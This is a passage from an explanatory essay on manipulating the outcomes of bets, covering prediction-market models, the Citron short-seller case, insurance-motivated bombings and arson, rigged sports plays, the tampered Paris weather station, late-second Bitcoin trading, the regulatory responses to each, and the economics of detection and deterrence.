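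This is the collusive equilibrium, in which neither of them can do better by changing only their own strategy. If both trade, the final price matches the result perfectly, but we can learn little from it about how good the instructor is.

The other equilibrium arises when Bob will almost certainly stay out of the market, so Alice can't count on a partner and has to forecast his honest rating. She sets the price at her best estimate of the average rating, and an observer can usually infer her private opinion from it. Her own rating may still be dishonest, because she rates in whichever direction she has bet.

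The switch between the two comes at a critical value of π, which depends on the scoring rule and on how sure Alice is of Bob's opinion. The examples suggest that collusion is the normal case. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives an example with a different scoring rule, the quadratic, in which Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob likes the instructor. The critical value is about 0.954, so the market is informative only if Bob stays away more than 95 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, it is 0.96 when Alice is 82 percent sure of Bob's opinion and 0.83 when she is almost undecided. Collusion is so common because Alice gives up little by stopping short of her best estimate, but if she goes too far and Bob does trade, he will turn against her.

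Alice and Bob lose nothing by rating dishonestly. C, p, L and S in the inequality are all zero, so any profit is enough to make it worthwhile. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to votes and ratings, but a poor guide to arson. Its setup resembles Augur, a prediction-market platform where the people who vote on how to settle a market can also bet on it.

Whether Bob trades is also random in the model, but in reality the prospect of profit would attract him. Giving other people a say in the outcome weakens the pair's control. Chakraborty and Das sketched a version with extra raters who rate honestly and don't trade. It still has two kinds of equilibrium, but the traders can no longer be certain of the result.

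### Cheaper ways to profit from the same bet

Someone who can move a price without doing damage has little reason to do any. In a prediction market, it may be enough that other traders expect him to act. A reader replying to Lsusr imagined buying a contract for $1 that pays $100 if he writes a post. Other traders see this, expect him to write it and bid the price up to $99. He can now sell for a $98 profit without writing the post. Writing it would earn him only $1 more, and something might prevent him from finishing.

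People who want to push down a share price usually make public claims about the company instead of sabotaging it. St. Jude's shares fell 8 percent after Muddy Waters' report, more than the average loss in any of the categories of cyber incident above. False claims can lower a price even further for a few hours. The Computer Crime Research Center compared Duronio's plan to the Emulex fraud, in which a fake press release cut Emulex's share price by more than half.

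A fake press release is plainly fraud, and honest criticism by someone who openly holds a short position is generally lawful. The conduct for which Andrew Left was convicted in June 2026 fell between these two cases. Left published share recommendations as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. According to the US Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*, he took positions before publishing, often in cheap options that expired the same day, then placed orders to close them at prices far from the targets he was announcing. Prosecutors said he made at least $21 million in profit between March 2018 and October 2023.

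In one of their examples, Left bet on a price rise. In November 2018 he bought Nvidia call options, which gain value when the share price rises, and then posted that Citron was buying the stock and expected it to reach $165 before $120. Nvidia was trading at about $143.64. Within two hours it was at $150 to $151, and he sold everything he had bought before the post, for a profit of at least $960,000. The next day the shares fell back to $144. Left had only needed to buy some options and write a few sentences, though his post did not necessarily cause all of the 4 to 5 percent rise.

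Prosecutors accused Left of misleading people who traded on his advice with half-truths, by announcing a position and a target price while secretly planning to get out within hours. Their case did not depend on showing that his reports were false. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026) notes that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticised. Left had published a disclaimer that he might trade at any time. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* explains that prosecutors answered that he should have written that he would. The jury convicted him on 13 counts and acquitted him on four that concerned trades in particular companies.

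The legal limit may still change, as Left said he would appeal. His lawyers also asked for a mistrial because the jurors had used an outdated form and found him guilty of an extra charge that was never part of the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026). Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, objects that the judge took the half-truth rule from a case about companies' own filings with regulators, and says Citron had no such duty to its readers.

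Even if the verdict stands, short sellers can easily comply with it. Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions when it published a report, and has since added the words "possibly all". A short seller who makes that disclosure and believes what he publishes can go on profiting from the price falls he causes, which is a better way to make money than planting a bomb or a logic bomb.

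But this explains restraint only among people with an audience. Left could move Nvidia's share price because investors had followed Citron for years, and Muddy Waters had a security firm's research to publish. Duronio, W. and Barnett had no such following. W. was an electrician, and his opinion of Borussia Dortmund's finances would not have moved its shares, so he could not have profited by publishing criticism instead of using a bomb.

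## Bets whose outcomes people do cause, and the rules that followed

Saboteurs in the stock market had to harm a company and then hope that investors reacted. Some bets are easier to win dishonestly. A life insurer pays when the insured person dies, and a bookmaker pays on a baseball pitch as soon as the umpire calls it. People have cheated on such bets often enough that legislators, sports leagues and exchanges have written rules against it. Many of these rules reduce what a cheat can win rather than increase the punishment.

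### Insurance and the buyer's own loss

On 1 November 1955 Jack Gilbert Graham hid a dynamite bomb in his mother's suitcase before she boarded United Airlines Flight 629 in Denver. It exploded minutes after take-off and killed all 44 people on board. Graham had insured her life for $37,500 with policies from an airport vending machine. He also resented her and expected to inherit from her, so the insurance was probably not his only motive. Six years earlier Albert Guay, a Quebec jeweller, had killed his wife and 22 other people with a bomb on an airliner after insuring her for $10,000.

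Arson for insurance money is less dramatic and much more common. In Boston in 1977, the authorities arrested 33 people, among them landlords, lawyers and insurance adjusters, over a series of fires in apartment buildings. A landlord who burns his own building already has access to it and doesn't have to guess how a market will react.

The main legal defence is older than any of these crimes. In the eighteenth century, Londoners could buy policies on the lives of people they had never met. The Life Assurance Act 1774 stopped this by making a life policy void unless the person it benefited had an interest in the insured life. It also limited the payout to the value of that interest. Under this requirement, known as insurable interest, the buyer must stand to lose from the harm the policy covers. Parliament may have worried more about gambling than about murder, but the law professors Macey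 and Enriques (2026) point out in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that the doctrine regulates the contract itself, before anyone misuses it.

If an owner insures a $300,000 warehouse for its full value, a fire leaves him no richer. If he could insure it for $600,000, he would make $300,000 from a fire, so the law does not let people buy fire cover for twice a building's value. A stranger with a policy on the warehouse would lose nothing in the fire, so the whole payout would be profit. The insurable interest requirement is meant to reduce G in the inequality to zero.

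It often fails to do so. A building's value to its owner can fall below the insured sum when tenants leave or the neighbourhood declines, and the owner then gains from a fire under a policy that was sound when he bought it. The gap is wider with life insurance, because courts do not try to put a price on close relatives' interest in each other's survival. They generally assume that the interest exists, which is true of most families but was not true of Graham's.

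American courts also require the interest only when the policy begins. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a patient's sale of his life insurance policy to his surgeon for $100 and an operation, although the surgeon then stood to gain if the patient died. The court distinguished a policy that someone had taken out as a wager from a valid one that its owner later sold in good faith.

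Courts fill part of the gap by refusing to pay a beneficiary who murdered the insured person, but this deters only killers who expect to be caught. When Graham bombed Flight 629, no federal law made it a crime to blow up an airliner, so Colorado tried him for murdering his mother and executed him in 1957. Congress responded to the bombing in 1956 by making it a federal crime to destroy civil aircraft.

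### Single plays in sport

A player can't easily lose a whole match on purpose without help, but he can spoil his own statistics alone. Bookmakers take "proposition bets" on such details, such as whether a basketball player will score more or fewer points than a stated number. In early 2024 Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors left two games within five minutes of coming on, saying he was hurt or ill. Gamblers who knew of the plan had bet that his totals would be low. One of them staked $80,000 to win $1.1 million, and the bookmaker found the bet so odd that it froze the money. The NBA banned Porter for life in April 2024, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy that July.

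Before the next season, the league and its betting partners stopped offering bets on low totals for players on short-term or "two-way" contracts, who earn the least. The rule assumes that highly paid players have too much to lose by cheating. In October 2025 prosecutors charged Terry Rozier, who had been earning more than $20 million a season, over a game in March 2023. They allege that he told a friend he would leave early, and that gamblers then bet more than $200,000 that his totals would be low. He pleaded not guilty. If the charges are true, a high salary does not reliably deter cheating.

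In baseball, people can bet on something even smaller, a single pitch. In November 2025 prosecutors charged two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging pitches so that gamblers could win bets on a pitch's speed or on whether it would be a ball (a pitch outside the zone where the batter is expected to hit it). Prosecutors said that the gamblers won more than $400,000 and that Ortiz received $5,000 for one pitch. Both men pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors revised the indictment in February 2026, and when Macey and Enriques discussed the case in August, they cited the charges but no verdict.

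They write that a pitcher controls the result of such a bet completely and that a bad pitch looks normal. The first claim is slightly too strong. In May 2025, according to the indictment, a batter swung at one of Clase's deliberately bad pitches, which made it a strike and cost the gamblers about $4,000. The second claim is better supported, because pitchers miss all the time. The wagers looked less normal, though, and a firm that monitors betting had flagged unusual stakes on two of Ortiz's pitches before anyone charged him.

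The day after prosecutors announced the charges, Major League Baseball said that bookmakers covering nearly all of the legal American market would accept no more than $200 on an individual pitch. They would also stop including pitches in parlays, which combine several bets into one with a much larger payout. At even odds, a gambler now needs 2,000 winning bets to make $400,000. A gang can still spread its money over many accounts, but each account takes effort to set up and adds another person who might talk. A pitcher can still throw a ball on purpose, but the cap makes it harder for anyone to pay him well for it.

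### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket lets people bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, these bets settled on readings from one Météo-France weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Météo-France is the national forecaster. Euronews (2026) reported that the sensor was near the airport's perimeter.

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the 15th the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C. It then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity fell sharply. People bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days' contracts, and each day drew more than twice the usual betting.

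NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a price of about half a cent for each $1 contract. The price was so low because other traders thought the question was settled, which was reasonable on a cooling evening. The $119 stake was still 20 times the trader's usual one. The account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

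Other winnings are less certain. DL News found that a handful of new accounts had won large sums on the two days. Euronews reported that one user made almost €30,000 on the first spike, but the same report gave the wrong date for the second spike, so the figure may be unreliable.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system, citing the data and physical findings on one of the instruments. A French weather association suspected a betting scam, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim. Users of online forums suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has proved how it was done. The April reports don't name a suspect or mention an arrest. The physical findings and the absence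 of a similar spike at nearby stations make tampering much more likely than a fault or freak weather. The evidence linking the winning trader to the tampering is the timing and size of the bet.

Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the anomaly, warned that a wrong reading could be dangerous, though whoever caused it may have thought the act harmless. Hallali noticed the anomaly because his firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. Such policies pay when a measurement crosses a threshold, without proof of loss, so a false reading could trigger an insurance payout as well as decide a bet.

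On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts on a station at another airport, Le Bourget, but a cheat could heat that thermometer instead. Using the median of three stations would be a stronger defence, because someone would have to tamper with at least two of them. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi agreed in August to settle some of its weather contracts on data from The Weather Company. Betting on climate and weather at Kalshi was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Whether the new source is harder to corrupt depends on how many instruments produce each number and whether anyone checks them against each other.

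France's gambling regulator went further and ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, according to *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026). Polymarket said in August that it was challenging the decision in court, and 24matins notes in *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) that users can get around the block. The regulator's complaint about integrity fits the thermometer case, though the regulator may have had other cases in mind.

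People can also tamper with settlement sources other than instruments. An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change his story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If he had given in, they could have won their bets without affecting the strikes themselves. With other contracts, the event itself is easy to cause. An arsonist, for example, can start a wildfire without access to a weather station. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reported that some platforms take bets on wildfires, which experts said could lead to disaster.

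### Bets on one's own conduct

In February 2026 George Santos, a former congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address, an outcome he could determine by going or staying away. To move the price in his favour, he posted misleading messages about his plans. In July the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, made him give up $17,569.98, fined him $17,500 and banned him from trading for three years.

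The fine roughly equals the profit, so someone in Santos's position who cares only about money would profit on average if the chance of being caught were below one half. This calculation leaves out the trading ban, legal fees and embarrassment. His public posts also made him unusually easy to catch. Deciding whether to attend a speech costs nothing and looks like any other change of plan.

Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, allegedly had a part in the raid, but he was one of many people acting on a decision made far above him. The raid would almost certainly have gone ahead if he had never opened a Polymarket account. He therefore had less control over the outcome than someone at the edge of an airport, who could single-handedly turn a losing temperature bet into a winning one.

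Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. According to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026), people online noticed the suspicious wager within hours, but prosecutors took about four months to build the case. Polymarket hired Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchains (public ledgers of transactions), to watch continuously for suspicious trades. A better source for settling the bet would not have helped, because nobody disputes that American forces captured Maduro.

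### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above its price at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new contract opens every five minutes. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) found that traders bought or sold Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to determine which bets won.

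Their model shows when this is profitable. Bitcoin's true value is equally likely to be σ above or σ below its starting price. One order arrives in each ordinary round of trading. With probability π it comes from someone who knows the true value, and otherwise from someone who buys or sells at random. Dealers can't tell which kind of trader placed the order, so a single buy raises the price by σπ from its starting level, and a single sell lowers it by the same amount.

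Suppose a manipulator has bought the contract and the order before the final round is a sell. The price, measured from its starting level, is −σπ, and the contract is about to expire worthless. If she now buys Bitcoin and the dealers take her order for an ordinary one, the price returns to zero, where the contract is worth 50 cents on average. She pays the starting price for Bitcoin worth σπ less, so the push costs her σπ. With σ = $1 and π = 0.3, she spends 30 cents to gain an average of 50. If the earlier order was a buy, she can collect her dollar without trading.

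Dealers learn to expect this. The model adds a small random error to the settlement price, since no single trader controls every exchange that feeds into it. If the error is up to 20 cents either way and dealers think one contract buyer in ten is a manipulator, a late buy now lifts the price only to about −6 cents. The contract is worth 35 cents and the push costs 24, so her gain from the push falls from 20 cents to 11. She therefore does best by manipulating only some of the time.

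The same suspicion hurts honest bettors. After anyone buys the contract, dealers give less weight to late purchases of Bitcoin, even those by people who know something, so the closing price tends to be worse for the contract's buyer. A manipulator can push the price back, but an ordinary buyer who paid the same amount for the contract cannot. The closing price also becomes a less accurate measure of what Bitcoin is worth.

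To test the model, Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before any such contracts existed (July to October 2025) and after the five-minute contract's launch (12 February to 8 April 2026). Polymarket settled the contract on an average across several exchanges, but Binance's price ended on the winning side about 85 percent of the time. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute window, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50 percent higher than before. This increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still priced between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end as in other windows. About a quarter of the final price move in those close windows reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted longer.

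Dai and colleagues then treated the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. When late trading in these windows ran against a side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time. Such favourites lost 1 percent of the time in normal windows. This difference is weaker evidence of manipulation than it looks, because any large late trade can overturn a result, whatever the trader's motive. The reversals, and the concentration of trading where a push could matter most, are better evidence of motive.

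The pushes came in a burst at the end, even when one side was far ahead. Dai and colleagues argue that this pattern doesn't fit hedging, an innocent explanation in which someone who has sold the contract buys Bitcoin to offset a possible loss. They say a hedger would build up the position gradually and would have almost nothing to hedge once the result was nearly certain.

The researchers counted 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, or about $10,000 each over two months, and broke even in the other windows. Ordinary bettors lost $7.6 million. Since the researchers identified the manipulators by their profits, some of the 821 may have been lucky.

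Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is a longer contract, which gives ordinary trading more time to move the price out of reach of a last-second push. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule, but late trading at its close rose by only about 7 percent, with no reversal. The second is to settle on an average price, because a push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average only a sixth as much as it moves the final price.

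Polymarket adopted the second remedy within weeks of press reports about the study. It began averaging over 30 seconds for the five-minute contract on 7 August, and lengthened this to 60 seconds on 14 August. The late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer decided results. The researchers applied the same method to the 79 days before the change and found 921 manipulators who had made $7.4 million. Over an equally long period afterwards, those accounts made $8,000. People selected for having won would tend to do worse later under any rules, so the change in trading is stronger evidence than the fall in profits. Even so, few rules against manipulation have been tested this clearly, and this one worked without identifying or punishing anyone.

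### Which contracts an exchange may list

American law lets regulators reject a contract before anyone trades it. Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has allowed the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest if they involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. A 2011 CFTC regulation went further and barred exchanges from listing any contracts on those subjects. The Act also requires every listed contract to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

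These rules are weaker in practice than they sound. Exchanges can usually list a contract by certifying themselves that it complies, and they listed more than 8,000 in May 2026, compared with about 220 in all of 2021. The prohibited subjects include gaming, but most of Kalshi's volume comes from sports contracts, which Kalshi says are not gaming. The Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the CFTC does not regulate. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new rules on how it judges the public interest.

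Macey and Enriques argue that prediction markets need stricter rules on manipulation than stock markets do, because the two serve different purposes. Companies raise money by selling shares and households save by buying them, so a regulator can't close the stock market to prevent cheating. It has to let people trade and punish those who break the rules. A prediction market's main product is a forecast. If an exchange declines to list a contract on a referee's next decision, the public loses little, because hardly anyone needs that forecast.

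They are mainly concerned with contracts whose outcome a trader can influence, which they call "corruption-prone", and they would keep the worst of these off exchanges altogether. They worry less about someone who buys an event contract merely to push up its price. That trader usually loses money, they argue, because the contract still settles at $0 or $1 according to what happens. They treat lies about the event as ordinary fraud. Their examples of corruption-prone contracts include bets on a single free throw, on whether an official resigns by a given date, and on website outages, flight delays and blackouts, which an employee or even an outsider could cause. Another example is a bet on the words a chief executive uses on a call with investors. The chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange once read out every word that people had bet he would say.

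Macey and Enriques take insurable interest as their model. An insurer can ask whether a customer owns the warehouse, but an exchange with thousands of anonymous traders can't easily ask each of them what they would lose in a blackout, so they would remove the contract for everyone. A factory that wanted protection against blackouts would then have to buy ordinary insurance. Macey and Enriques make exceptions for contracts that have a real use as protection, such as bets on interest rates, and for contracts where rigging would be easy to spot, such as bets on the winner of a reality show.

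The hardest part is deciding which bets to forbid. Macey and Enriques consider bets on who wins a game much safer than bets on one play, partly because a cheat can't know whether other players are cheating in the opposite direction. That seems optimistic, since baseball banned eight members of the Chicago White Sox over the 1919 World Series, and gamblers had not needed to worry much about rival cheats on the other team. Macey and Enriques also think a contract on a biological attack on Israel should be forbidden but see no problem with one on regime change in Iran. Very few people could bring about regime change, and they would have larger motives than a bet, but some ways of doing it would involve killing people.

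Other scholars, whom they cite, would allow more contracts, treat any manipulation of an outcome as an offence in itself, and rely on aggressive enforcement afterwards. This preserves more forecasts and can work against someone as conspicuous as Santos. It is much less likely to work against a pitcher who throws wide or someone who warms a thermometer, because investigators must first notice the manipulation. For those contracts, it is safer to limit stakes, average measurements or refuse to list the bet.

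### What makes an outcome easy to cause

In nearly all of these cases, one person could cause the outcome alone. A landlord could burn his building, and a pitcher could miss on purpose. One large order can decide even a bet on Bitcoin's price, which a vast number of people trade, if the price is close to the line with ten seconds left. A contract's design can therefore give an individual power that he would not have over the price for a day or a month.

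The act usually cost little money as well. In the sports cases and the Paris case, the cheat could also tell himself that the only victims were bookmakers or other gamblers. Graham's bomb was cheap too, but he had to be willing to kill his mother and a planeload of strangers. Many people could insure a relative and arrange an accident, but hardly any do. Expense can't explain their restraint, since Graham could easily afford dynamite. Conscience, affection and fear of the police are more likely explanations.

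Pitchers miss, players get hurt, old buildings catch fire and Bitcoin's price jumps by chance, so the event alone seldom proves that anyone cheated. Investigators often had to start from the bets, and the cases they found may be the clumsier ones. The Paris thermometer, for example, rose five degrees in 12 minutes on a cooling evening. An extra degree on a warm afternoon could also have decided a contract, and Météo-France might never have sent anyone to inspect the sensor.

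## The chance of being caught and what punishment adds

A cheat who makes an outcome look natural still has to collect the winnings, and the payout connects him to the event. The bet that earns the profit (G in the inequality) therefore also raises the chance of being caught (p). The loss if caught (L) depends mostly on courts and employers.

### Why a profitable trade is evidence

Anyone who buys a put option through a broker creates a record of what he bought, when he bought it and whose account paid, and he can't delete it afterwards. If he then burns down a warehouse to win that bet, the record is evidence of his motive, whereas someone who did it out of spite may never have told anyone why he wanted to.

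Many people are betting against a company at any given time, and some of them will profit from a stranger's crime, so a bet alone isn't suspicious. The record of a bet becomes useful evidence when the bet is unusual for its owner and fits the timing of the harm. Suppose one person in 10,000 makes a large bet against a company in the week before an attack on it. Among a million possible suspects, about 100 innocent people would have made such a bet. Investigators couldn't charge them all, but they could check each one for access to the scene, which the culprit must have had. If only one person in 1,000 had that access, the expected number of innocent people with both the bet and the access is 0.1.

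This arithmetic assumes that betting and access are unrelated, so it works badly for a firm's own employees, who have access and also trade its shares more than strangers do. It suits an outsider such as the Dortmund bomber. One order placed from the team's hotel linked him to both the bet and the scene.

The records also give investigators time. In October 2019, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued two former London investment bankers over alleged insider trading. Both consented to final judgments, which the court entered in February 2026 (SEC, *Benjamin Taylor and Darina Windsor*, 2026).

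### From an alert to a name

Regulators usually have to start from the trading and work back to a person. *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?* (Patel and Putniņš, 2021) describes SONAR, a surveillance system run by the American brokerage industry's own regulator. SONAR looks for abnormal prices and trading, and matches them with company filings.

An alert shows only that trading was unusual before some news. Investigators then ask brokers who traded, and ask the company and its advisers who knew the news early. If the same name is on both lists, or someone on one list is a friend of someone on the other, investigators have a reason to ask for messages and computer logs. The SEC has a specialist unit for this work, with its own Analysis and Detection Center. The law firm Norris McLaughlin counted five such cases in the last week of July 2022.

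According to Securities Lawyer 101 (2026), the SEC alleges in a recent complaint that one defendant opened confidential documents about the 2022 takeover of SailPoint, a software company, on a law firm's servers. Several defendants allegedly bought SailPoint shares or options before the announcement, and one message sent afterwards read "Ship just sailed!!!" If the allegations are true, the server log shows who knew about the takeover, the brokerage records show who bought, and the message makes an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

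In a sabotage case, the second list contains the people who could have caused the harm, and the police can start compiling it before anyone has looked at a trade. Tips can also start an investigation. Since 2010 the SEC has paid people who report violations, and by 2016 it had received more than 14,000 tips, about 1,000 of them on insider trading.

The route can fail at several points. A foreign exchange may not know its customers' names or may refuse to disclose them. A trader who looks suspicious may simply have guessed well. Investigators may be convinced that someone is guilty and still lack the evidence for a trial.

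### How often the authorities catch comparable offenders

Nobody can count the sabotage that escaped notice, so the best guide to p is research on similar crimes. The closest financial one is insider trading. Patel and Putniņš collected 453 American cases from 1996 to 2016 in which the authorities prosecuted someone for trading ahead of a takeover or quarterly earnings announcement. If an announcement led to no prosecution, there may have been no illegal trading, or the authorities may have missed it. To separate these possibilities, Patel and Putniņš jointly estimated two equations, one for the probability that someone traded illegally before an announcement and one for the probability that the authorities prosecuted if someone did.

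The method needs facts that affect only one of the two probabilities. For example, a jump in trading the day before an announcement may alert a regulator, but it can't have influenced the insider, who had to decide earlier. How easily a share normally trades, by contrast, may influence his decision without alerting anyone.

Patel and Putniņš estimate that illegal trading preceded 19.8 percent of takeovers and that the authorities prosecuted 13.8 percent of it (95 percent confidence interval 12.0 to 15.8). They estimate that 5.1 percent of earnings announcements involved illegal trading and that the authorities prosecuted 14.3 percent of it (interval 11.1 to 16.6).

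These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume the two equations are correct. The authorities brought insider trading cases over 365 of 6,712 takeovers, or 5.4 percent. If illegal trading preceded one takeover in five, the prosecution rate was about 28 percent, twice the model's estimate of 13.8 percent. If the model's estimate is right, illegal trading preceded about two takeovers in five. Patel and Putniņš regard the model as well calibrated because it predicts prosecutions in 3 to 4 percent of takeovers, but the gap is large enough that "between a seventh and a quarter" is a safer summary than 14 percent.

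The rate has also varied over time, rising for takeovers from about 5 percent in 1996 to 30 percent in 2007, then falling to about 10 percent during the financial crisis. People who are never prosecuted may still have been noticed. From 2003 onwards, the authorities made between 776 and 980 informal inquiries a year into suspected insider trading that led to no prosecution, and prosecuted about 50 cases a year.

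*Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017) examined 1,859 American takeovers between 1996 and 2012. It found that in 467 of them, a quarter, trading in the target company's options was abnormally heavy in the 30 days before the announcement. Excluding every deal where news, rumours, share price movements or other public information might explain the trading left 236. The SEC had brought insider trading cases over 24 of those, about 10 percent.

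This 10 percent is not a detection rate, because some of the 236 deals probably involved no crime. At the significance level Augustin and colleagues used, chance alone could flag as many as 93 of the 1,859 takeovers. Still, the SEC had sued over about 8 percent of all the takeovers in the sample, so a lawsuit was hardly more likely when there was unexplained option trading.

Quieter offences are even harder to detect. Patel and Putniņš cite an estimate that the American and Canadian authorities catch one in 300 manipulations of a share's closing price.

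Frauds by companies come to light more often. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited the energy company Enron, to study how often. When Enron's fraud became public in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers searched them for other frauds. The study looked only at frauds that began before this scrutiny, so managers could not have been behaving better in anticipation of it.

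The estimate is the share of firms where fraud comes to light under ordinary scrutiny, divided by the share under intense scrutiny. If those shares were 3 and 9 percent, and the two groups of firms were equally honest, ordinary scrutiny would catch at most a third of frauds. The actual data give a best estimate of 33 percent, with a confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This is an upper bound because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. It also assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other firms beforehand, which earlier accounting research supports. "Fraud" is used loosely here, because most of the companies settled and no court ruled on what their managers had intended.

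The usual measure for physical crimes is the clearance rate, the share of reported offences for which police arrest someone or identify a culprit they can't arrest, for instance because he has died. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts this at 47.4 percent for violent crimes and 17.4 percent for property crimes. According to jasher's *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, the rate for murder rose from roughly 50 percent in 2021 and 2022 to about 66.5 percent in 2025. The post attributes part of the improvement to fewer murders and part to a smaller share of them being shootings, which are harder to solve.

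Arsonists are much more likely to get away with it. Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates For US Law Enforcement* quotes an FBI figure of 25.2 percent for arsons cleared in 2022. An older table in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, *Arsons cleared by arrest*, gives 18.5 percent for 1995, and 17.4 percent for factories and other industrial buildings. In nearly half of the cases police solved that year, those arrested were under 18. An adult who plans a fire for profit is probably harder to catch than a teenager. The true rate must also be lower than the published one, because the published rate leaves out any arson that passed for an accident.

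### Why sabotage should attract more investigation

An insider who trades quietly has no obvious victim, and nobody complains, because the people who sold him their shares wanted to sell anyway. A bombing, a poisoning or a wrecked computer system has victims who call for help the same day, and the authorities can look for the culprit by examining the damage as well as tracing the money.

Suppose the evidence at the scene leads to him with probability a, and the trade leads to him independently with probability b. Then

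p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

With 25 percent for the arson and 14 percent for the trade, p is about 36 percent. Replacing the arson figure with the 2025 figure for murder raises p to about 71 percent.

These figures are rough. The value of b should be higher in a sabotage case, because detectives investigating one bombing need only check the bets on one company, while a regulator who watches the whole market has to choose among many odd trades. The value of a should be lower, because police solve many killings by looking first at people who knew the victim, and someone who kills an executive to move a share price is likely to be a stranger. Of 15,522 homicide victims in the FBI's detailed data for 2025, police recorded a stranger as the offender in only 2,454 cases, though in others they never learned who the offender was.

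If the sabotage passes for an accident, a is close to zero, and p falls to whatever the trade alone contributes. It may fall further, because a regulator who sees a well-timed bet before a factory fire may think the trader was lucky. After a computer attack from abroad, investigators may know that a crime took place, and even who committed it, but be unable to arrest anyone.

### Becker's model

If catching people is difficult, a government can try to compensate by punishing the ones it catches more heavily. The economist Gary Becker worked out when this should succeed. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats a crime as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if it leaves him better off than other uses of his time and money. Let Y be his income if he commits the crime and goes free, f the punishment in money terms, and U(x) the satisfaction he gets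 from an income of x. He then expects

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

A risk-neutral person cares only about the average amount of money, so for him this reduces to Y − pf. A 10 percent chance of losing $100,000 deters him as much as a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, because each costs him $10,000 on average. Police and courts are expensive, while a larger fine costs a government almost nothing. Becker concluded that if every offender were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be to let p fall almost to zero and make the punishment enormous.

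Most people are not exactly risk-neutral. Take someone with $1 million whose satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth, so that each further dollar matters less to him. He would pay up to about $10,200 to escape a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000, but up to $19,900 to escape a 1 percent chance of losing everything. More severe punishment therefore deters him more than an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction. The reverse is true of a person who enjoys risk.

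Judges had long said that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its severity. In Becker's model, this can be true only if offenders, on balance, like risk. He accepted that conclusion and cited early studies of seven serious crimes in American states that supported it.

The model is limited by what an offender can pay. Someone with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fine costs him only $500 on average, while a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 fine costs him $5,000. Few people could pay the $3.1 million that a court ordered Roger Duronio to pay after his attack on UBS PaineWebber. Prison is one way to punish people who can't pay a large enough fine.

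Duronio's case also shows that when the prize is small, even a low chance of prison should be enough to deter sabotage. If he valued a year of freedom at $60,000, his 97-month sentence cost him $485,000, leaving aside the restitution. Even if his attack had been certain to win back the $17,500 missing from his bonus, it would have been worth the risk only if his chance of going to prison was below 3.6 percent. If the prize were $500,000, the same sentence would not deter a risk-neutral person even if it were certain.

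### What the evidence says about certainty and severity

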